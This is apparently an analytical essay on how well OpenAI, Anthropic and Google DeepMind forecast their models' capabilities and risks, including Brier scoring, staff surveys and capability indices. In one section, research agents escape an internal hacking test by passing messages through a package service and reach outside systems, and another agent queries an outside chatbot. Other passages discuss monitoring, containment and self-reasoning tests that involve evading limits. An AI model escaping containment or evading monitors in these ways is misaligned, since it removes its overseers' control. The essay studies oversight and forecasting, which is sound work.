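Loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, and even a weak model gets some of them right. But a dangerous ability may depend on a long series of steps that all have to work. Breaking into a company's network, for example, might take 20 steps, and a failure at any of them would end the attack.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
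|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer who tested the first model ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no successful attacks, and might conclude that the danger was remote. A moderate improvement at each step would then produce a model whose attacks succeeded more than a third of the time.

The HumanEval method has the same weakness. It works only for problems that every smaller model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. A very low pass rate is hard or impossible to estimate, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. But the abilities that developers most need warning about are often ones that smaller models rarely show.

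Developers can partly avoid this problem by measuring each step separately. They would still have to guess which steps an attack needs, and a capable model may find a route that nobody listed. The result also depends on what the developer adds later, such as tools, further training or more time to work.

Some abilities don't improve steadily as models grow. The Hindsight Neglect task asks models to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among models smaller than GPT-4, the larger ones had done worse, so extending the trend would have meant predicting a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it. GPT-4 also scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI published no prediction for that exam and could not have derived one from the loss formula alone.

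### What became of the pledge

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins". This would have been stricter than the 2023 experiment, in which the HumanEval predictions only had to be ready before training ended.

No registered prediction, or score for one, appears to be public for any later model up to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI may still have made some privately. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that it puts a lot of effort into "making testable predictions", though its large training runs are experiments and "we are sometimes surprised by their results". A company also has good commercial reasons to predict what an expensive training run will produce and to hide those predictions from competitors.

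OpenAI pledged to register predictions, not necessarily to publish them, so it may have kept its pledge in private. But it also hoped the practice would become "a common goal in the field", and other developers can't learn much from predictions they never see. OpenAI could protect its secrets by giving sealed predictions to an outside auditor and publishing only the scores.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity, another way of expressing loss, has changed over time. It proposes using perplexity with other tests to judge when a model has reached an agreed safety threshold. Outsiders could extend the published trend to make their own forecasts, but these would be no more useful for predicting specific dangers than the GPT-4 loss forecast was.

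OpenAI has also set itself dated goals. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that by September 2026 the company would have an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, with a more capable AI researcher to follow by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

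This is closer to a scored forecast than anything else OpenAI has recently published about its own progress, but it is weak evidence of calibration. Altman gave a date without a probability, and OpenAI both worked to make the prediction come true and judged the result. The definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. In the six months before the announcement, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

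### Forecasts in the Preparedness Framework

In the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (December 2023), OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it could "develop lead times on safety and security measures". If protections against hackers take six months to build, a company needs to know at least six months ahead that it will have a model that requires them.

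The central rules in the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, depend on what a model can already do. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

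A rule that applies once a model crosses a threshold can work without a forecast, but it is hard to follow without one. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and the company may not learn this until it tests a partly trained model. Anthropic has made its own forecasting commitments, and the European Union asks developers, in its code of practice, to estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk.

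### How much warning OpenAI gave on hacking

A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws at every severity level in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also counts if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The table compares OpenAI's public warnings, including an earlier one about biological weapons, with what followed.

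| Threshold | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology | June 2025: coming models could reach it | July 2025: ChatGPT Agent reached it |
| High, cyber | December 2025: each new model could reach it | February 2026: OpenAI released the first model it treated as High |
| Critical, cyber | 7 August 2026: OpenAI could not rule it out for Astra | 1 September 2026: OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it |

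OpenAI had some evidence for its December 2025 warning. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November, and that the company expected the trend to continue. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. That was a sensible way to prepare, but "could" is too vague to score. The result isn't an independent check either, because OpenAI both issued the warning and decided which model to treat as High.

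There seems to have been no comparable public warning about Critical. OpenAI's statement of 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reported the result of testing Astra rather than a forecast. The company wrote that it had reached its conclusion the night before, based on evaluations "over the past few days". It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, at High.

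OpenAI then paused Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. It acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. A longer lead time would have let it do more of this work before it had such a model. Still, OpenAI acted on the result. Fortune (2026) reported that a two-week training pause that summer, which also followed a security incident in July, was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

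The pause had a limited effect on OpenAI's research as a whole because researchers moved much of their work to other models. In the week after 7 August, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analyzed, but the shift to other models made up for about 85% of that fall.

The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test Astra, also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result doesn't show whether Astra met either condition for Critical. It also can't show that anyone predicted the improvement, because Irregular needed a finished model to test.

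Tests of earlier models had already pointed to fast progress. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI could base a forecast on results like that one and on the jump from 27% to 76% in late 2025.

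In December 2025, OpenAI could have made a useful forecast such as "a 30% chance that one of our models reaches Critical in cyber by the end of 2026". One forecast would prove little, but OpenAI could have given similar probabilities for several thresholds and dates, and updated them after each model. The record would now show whether OpenAI had been surprised.

### The model that nobody was monitoring

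In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release and that was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated left messages for one another in a service OpenAI used to manage software packages, and reached the internet through it.

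OpenAI was not monitoring that model. The company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on models its staff were using and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

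Nobody seems to have published this judgment as a forecast, but OpenAI relied on it when deciding what to watch. Like the Iraq estimate, this is a single failure, which can't show that an organization is usually overconfident. But it shows that a decision about monitoring can contain an unstated risk forecast that nobody will score unless something goes wrong.

OpenAI now monitors far more of its research, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In August, it also set a standard that could be checked against later events. The monitoring system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

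On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a badly configured internet address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The system detected this within 15 minutes, and someone began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If the alarm was of the most serious kind, detection was fast enough to meet the standard, but the response was much too slow. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

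By November, OpenAI was relying on containment that should work even when the company misjudges a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's account of the document, OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on a model's good behavior alone to prevent harm during research. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors everything they do, and can cut off their output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, not counting the time people need to decide.

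This is a reasonable answer to poor forecasts, but OpenAI still has to predict whether the barriers will hold. It already tests them by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. Before each attempt, the engineers could write down the probability that the models will get out. Results would come within days, so they would soon have dozens of scored forecasts about something that matters.

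### Whether staff can disagree

An organization is more likely to notice that it underestimates a danger if its employees can say so. It is unclear which team at OpenAI would do this. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

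OpenAI has a formal channel for some disagreements. Any employee can propose that the company disclose a safety incident, and if people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. But this applies only after something has gone wrong. If employees could also record their own forecasts of a model's danger rating before the tests, perhaps anonymously, OpenAI could later check whether the people who disagreed with their managers had been right.

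## Anthropic's forecasts, staff surveys and outside reviews

In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027. It gave no probability, and the forecast period has not quite ended. Anthropic also used to require staff to forecast how its models would do in the next round of safety tests, but none of those forecasts appears to be public. By February 2026, most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that one severe risk was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed with the judgment but found the evidence for it inadequate.

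### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic made its prediction when it announced its recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan. The term "powerful AI" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

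Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried to make the prediction testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025. He would consider it clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of the following: carry on AI research with almost no human help, take over the remote research work of a typical company in most scientific fields, or do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. Under this rule, people could still argue about whether Anthropic had been right if AI automated its own development but couldn't do most office work.

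Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. The company wrote in its announcement that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but in the recommendations only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt used 50% as a working assumption for Anthropic's probability and put his own at about 6%. The table gives the Brier score for each number.

| Probability of powerful AI by the deadline | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
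|---|---|---|
| 25% (a reading of "could") | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| 50% (Greenblatt's assumption about Anthropic) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 6% (Greenblatt's own estimate) | 0.884 | 0.004 |

If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, Anthropic's forecast will look good or mediocre depending on which of its sentences people score. If the company meant a 50% chance, the forecast will get the same score whether or not powerful AI arrives in time.

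### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

Greenblatt worked backwards from a powerful AI that finishes training in March 2027. He took the timeline of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and compressed it to about 60% of its length. On that schedule, by March 2026 AI would complete most engineering tasks that take an AI company's employee a day. The length of those tasks would grow to two weeks by June and many months by September. AI would do nearly all research engineering by December 2026 and nearly all AI research by February 2027.

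He expected progress to be three to four times slower, so that December 2026 would look roughly like March 2026 on the compressed schedule. His main evidence was METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Extending the trend gave tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, or three hours if AI had to succeed 80% of the time. He also doubted that AI would speed up AI research very much before it could do nearly everything. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster.

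The objection he took most seriously was that AI could barely do this kind of software work 18 months earlier, so the trend was short and perhaps a poor guide. This made him less certain, but he still thought several steps separated good automated engineers from a country of geniuses.

Greenblatt also wrote in advance that he would raise his estimate for early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making research engineers about three times as productive and usually finishing tasks that take several weeks. He wanted Anthropic to publish intermediate predictions too, because people need to know before 2027 whether to prepare for powerful AI that year. The only such prediction he knew of was about how much code AI would write.

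### What Anthropic says now

Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn the prediction. Its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like it. Amodei has since returned to the subject several times. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January, gave a range with no upper limit. In a June essay, he made the date depend on continued scaling.

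| Date | Statement about powerful AI | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Could come as early as 2026, or take much longer | 2026 or later |
| March 2025 | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Could be one to two years away, or considerably further | Early 2027 or later |
| June 2026 | Likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

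The expected wait was a year or two in January and still a year or two in June, which suggests the expected date has slipped, but the statements are too vague to be sure.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, this counts against one of Greenblatt's reasons for doubt. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would develop its successors by itself. He presumably thinks such self-improvement has not happened yet, but it wasn't due until February 2027 even on Greenblatt's compressed schedule.

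Anthropic can also affect whether its prediction comes true. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast had no exception for a voluntary delay. If powerful AI arrives a month or two late, Anthropic could fairly say that its own caution contributed, but a six-week delay wouldn't explain why it arrived a year late.

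Anthropic has a commercial reason to predict fast progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as saying that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, without which it will lose to its rivals. This incentive is a reason to want a record of Anthropic's forecasts with probabilities attached, though it doesn't show that the forecasts are inflated.

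### Ninety percent of whose code?

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei made a prediction with a much earlier deadline. He thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

The first deadline passed in September 2025. Greenblatt said that autumn that, as he understood it, the prediction had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. Amodei didn't specify whether he meant Anthropic's code, the AI industry's or everyone's, or what counts as code. Suppose engineers at a company add 10,000 lines to its products, 7,000 of them written by AI. They also use 30,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 29,000 of them written by AI. AI has then written 70% of the code the company keeps and 90% of all the code.

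Greenblatt thought AI probably wrote a majority of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to its shared codebase, and an even larger share of their single-use scripts. In June 2026, nine months after the first deadline, Amodei wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". That could mean 60% or 95%, so it doesn't settle whether the forecast came true, even at the companies where AI writes the most code.

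Even if we knew exactly how much code AI wrote, we would know little about how useful it was. Anthropic's employees estimated in late 2025 that Claude was making them 20% to 40% faster, although it was already writing much of their code. Both can be true. An engineer might spend 30% of her week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, checking the result and going to meetings. If AI instantly does 90% of the coding, she saves 27% of her week and can get about 37% more done.

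Amodei could have avoided most of this dispute by predicting, for example, a 70% chance that AI would write at least 90% of the lines added to Anthropic's main codebase in September 2025. Anthropic could then have published the count in October.

### Forecasting the next round of tests

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, began in September 2023 with an ambitious demand on its forecasters. Tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed would still be below the danger threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute. (Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method.)

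On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought this posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly as models grew, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

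In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) in force from May 2025 required staff to estimate how much widely available techniques for getting more out of a model might improve, and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round of testing began. The company would normally start another full round after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in technique.

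These forecasts would have been easy to score. A tester could give a 70% chance that a model would solve at least half the tasks in the next round, and check the result about six months later. Anthropic said it would try to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them for judgments about risk. It would have needed scores to know whether they were improving, but neither the forecasts nor any scores appear to be public.

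Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer calls for staff to forecast the next round of tests. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses its models' dangers and safeguards. Each report must also review past events, but only changes in safeguards, decisions to use new models internally, and changes to Anthropic's safety goals or failures to meet them. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to say whether its last estimate of a model's abilities was right.

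Anthropic grades itself on its safety goals. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched some planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Like OpenAI's research intern, these were goals the company setting them could make happen, so they hardly test Anthropic's forecasting.

The policy still contains one forecast, in the definition of a threshold. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, probably because of AI's own contribution. If developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double that rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

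To apply this rule, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July, when it admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This resembles the threshold but uses a different baseline. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed significantly, and AI was already writing much of its code in 2025.

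In 2024, Anthropic accepted rough predictions because progress was smooth. Amodei now says progress has become drastically faster. Such a change might make quantitative predictions necessary, but Anthropic had dropped even the request for informal ones from its policy several months before he noticed it.

### Sixteen employees and one question

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could automate research. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out the threshold for AI research by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Models were becoming too capable for this method. In January, Amodei had cited METR's estimate that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could do tasks that take a person about four hours with 50% reliability. Anthropic wrote on 10 February that ruling out the threshold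 now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

If staff had predicted the next model's results on the same tests and scored those predictions, they would at least know whether the tests had become too easy sooner than they expected. An accurate forecast would also have given them time to build harder tests.

Instead, Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

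Eleven people gave that answer, and five gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted the five and concluded that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its Risk Report then said that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not say.

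The survey question asked for a forecast with a three-month deadline, but the answers would be nearly impossible to score because an employee who thought the chance was 5% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%. If the model didn't become a drop-in replacement, the first would have a Brier score of 0.0025 and the second 0.2025. The difference matters even more for judging risk, because a 45% chance of automating an entry-level researcher's job is not reassuring.

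### METR's objections

METR rated how serious it thought each weakness was. None of them, in its view, was severe enough to overturn the report's main conclusion.

| Weakness in the evidence | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50% | Significant |
| Employees may judge AI's effect on their own work badly | Significant |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant |
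| Anthropic gave no argument that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Contacting only some employees could bias their answers | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording could encourage low answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |

METR doubted the employees' judgment partly because of its own trial of how well software developers estimate AI's effect on their productivity. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could say how much better it might become with improved tools.

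The objection about speed is that every employee could correctly answer "unlikely" to the question Anthropic chose to ask, even if progress were about to become dangerously fast. AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyze the results while people only decided what to study. Research would not be fully automated, but progress could still become dangerously fast.

The wording may also have made low answers more likely. Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL 4 is a stricter level of safeguards, and told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees who did expect them had to contradict the form.

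METR was probably too lenient about the follow-up, because checking only the inconvenient answers can bias a survey even if every conversation is fair. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but they gave no sign of strong pressure on the employees, which is a good reason not to suspect Anthropic of bullying anyone. Still, the follow-up raised the share of reassuring answers from 69% to 94%. Anthropic didn't contact the other eleven employees, so if two of them had also misunderstood the question and given answers that were too low, nobody would have found out.

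The small sample seems less important, as METR's rating implies. Surveying a hundred employees would be no better than surveying sixteen if they all shared the same wrong impression of the model.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) says that it would probably have disagreed if the Risk Report had been its only evidence. Private information from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, made a low risk more plausible. METR's own tests persuaded it, along with months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

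That record is good evidence about the model's abilities, but Anthropic didn't have it in February. METR (2026) had also relied on hindsight in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It agreed that the risk was very low but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A developer doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model, so METR's agreement doesn't show that Anthropic's way of judging the risk was reliable.

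METR published two versions of its review. In the second, it dropped two criticisms because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report by disclosing the missing survey answer and saying that the question concerned only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR kept its other objections and recommended that readers use the original version. It also advised Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions neutrally, and either add an option such as "<1% chance" or let employees enter any percentage.

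### Is outside review a substitute for a scored record?

Outside review, unlike scoring, can find problems with a forecast before the outcome is known. METR read the survey questions, found a miscounted answer and pointed out a way harm could occur that Anthropic had missed in its argument. A scored record may also be nearly useless for forecasts of catastrophes. If a company called the risk from each of ten models "very low" when it was really 5% each time, there would still be a 60% chance that nothing went wrong.

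But METR's review was slow for such a fast-moving field. METR began work on 6 March, gave Anthropic both versions of the review on 27 April and published them in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the Risk Report nor the review covered. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the next Risk Report came out in August but described the situation on 15 July, and that a month had become a long time to be out of date. Amodei dates the acceleration in AI progress to roughly that summer, so the report may have missed much of it. A forecast for the following six months would have given readers some idea of how long the report's conclusions were likely to hold.

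Anthropic also has a good deal of control over when outsiders review its reports. Its policy requires a full review only if Anthropic both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and removes important information from the public report. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the policy doesn't require the review that might catch the mistake. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, gained the power to request a review. Mowshowitz reports that the Trust did not use this power for the August report, and he thinks it should next time.

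For the February report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing from the text. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove only sensitive details. Under the current policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

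A reviewer who examines one report can't tell whether Anthropic's judgments are usually right. Anthropic asks its reviewers to assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, but not to compare its earlier forecasts with events. It also plans a yearly outside review that will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". American intelligence agencies made a similar choice in their reviews of reports.

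Anthropic could check some of its past judgments. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage, it argued that the risk from two Claude models was very low and that this assessment would also apply to future models within certain limits, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The second claim was a prediction about models Anthropic had not yet finished testing. To check it, Anthropic could list the later models that fell within those limits and say whether its tests of each one supported the original assessment. It does not appear to have published such a comparison.

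Outsiders could now keep a better record of Anthropic's forecasts. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-level access so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models. They had started work by November. Before each round of tests, they could ask staff to predict the results and give a probability for each prediction, then score the predictions afterward. Results from the same model would be correlated, but a few rounds would probably be enough to reveal severe overconfidence. If the 16 employees had given probabilities in February, Anthropic could have scored them in May, although someone would first have had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job.

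## Google DeepMind's capability trend line and commissioned forecasts

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has used outside forecasters and a trend line to judge how quickly AI is becoming more capable. In 2024 it published professional forecasters' estimates of when AI would do well on its tests for dangerous abilities, but nobody appears to have scored them for accuracy. In October 2026 it reported that AI was not significantly speeding up its research as a whole. The next month, its chief said that AI helping to build AI was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true, but Google has not published the measurements needed to check them.

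### Forecasts from outside the company

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a set of tests covering four kinds of ability and tried them on the first Gemini models.

| Ability | Example of what a model had to do |
|---|---|
| Persuasion and deception | Talk someone into donating money, or into believing something false |
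| Cybersecurity | Break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text |
| Self-proliferation | Install and run a language model on a new server |
| Self-reasoning | Notice a limit in its own software and change the settings to get around it |

Google DeepMind's researchers found no strong dangerous abilities but saw some early warning signs. They also commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to estimate when AI would reach high scores on the tests. The forecasters' median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

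These forecasts were easier to score than most of the AI companies' own predictions. A median date implies a 50% chance that the event will happen by then, so nobody has to guess how confident the forecasters were. The forecasters also had no Gemini product to defend, unlike the Google employees whose bets on their own company's projects were too optimistic. But they presumably knew less than Google's staff about how large the next models would be.

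By December 2026, any question with a median date in 2025 could be scored. Questions with later median dates can also be scored if the forecasters gave probabilities for earlier years.

The cybersecurity questions should be the easiest to settle, and models have probably already passed the tests they refer to. OpenAI's Astra can solve many hacking challenges that are based on real systems and are much harder than most of the 2024 exercises. Google released some of its test tasks in 2024, so outsiders could run current models on them, though the models may have seen solutions during training. The persuasion questions would cost more to settle, because researchers would have to recruit people for the models to persuade.

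Google has also changed what it tests. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four main areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. It adds an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Self-proliferation and self-reasoning are no longer separate areas. A company that replaces its tests has little reason to revisit its forecasts about the old ones, so it should check whether those forecasts were right before it retires the tests.

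### Combining many tests into one number

Google now also tracks its models with a General Capability Index, which combines benchmark results into a single measure. Developers need such a measure to follow progress for more than a year or two, because models soon get nearly everything right on an old benchmark, and scores on a new benchmark can't be compared directly with earlier models' scores on the old one.

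Google's index is internal, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a public method for the same problem, which Epoch developed with researchers at Google DeepMind. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one with a difficulty of 4 would give these scores:

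| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The same improvement, from 3 to 4, adds 3 points on the easy benchmark and 23 on the hard one. Someone who looked only at the easy benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped. The method takes a large table of real scores and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit them best. It can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they did take.

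But the resulting scale has no natural unit. Suppose that every 7 points on an index correspond to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model can finish. If a developer's models gain 14 points a year, progress looks steady on the index, but the length of the tasks they can finish quadruples each year, from one hour to four hours in the first year and to 16 hours in the second. Whether progress is accelerating therefore depends partly on how the developer measures it.

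### Drawing the line

Epoch AI's public index shows how a trend line works. Epoch reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). O1-mini scored 136.6. A line rising from there at 14 points a year would reach 153.2 by 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0.

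This close match isn't a forecast, because nobody had to commit to the slope before Gemini 3 Pro's score could influence it. The score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about six months of progress, so one model's score can't reveal a modest change in pace.

The starting date can matter even more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. Google's trend reportedly begins in late 2024, after that acceleration. If a developer's models keep improving at their 2025 rate, progress will look steady against a line fitted from late 2024 but much faster than before against one fitted to 2022 and 2023.

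Both descriptions would be accurate, but they could lead to different safety decisions. The September 2025 version of Google's safety framework set one capability threshold at the point where AI has been used to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. Google needs to say which years count as historical and decide what caused any acceleration. The change in 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and may not have come from AI doing research.

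### Argon's score

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the General Capability Index had risen at a steady rate, but that Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed the above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

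An outside index also shows a large improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points, the same as GPT-6 Astra. That is 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash range, but only 12 above Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the 23 points reflect the gap of more than seven months between Google's releases outside the Flash range.

Argon also wrote more to get its score, averaging 62,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra. A model can often do better by working longer on a problem. In an index that records only scores, that gain would look like an improvement in the model itself.

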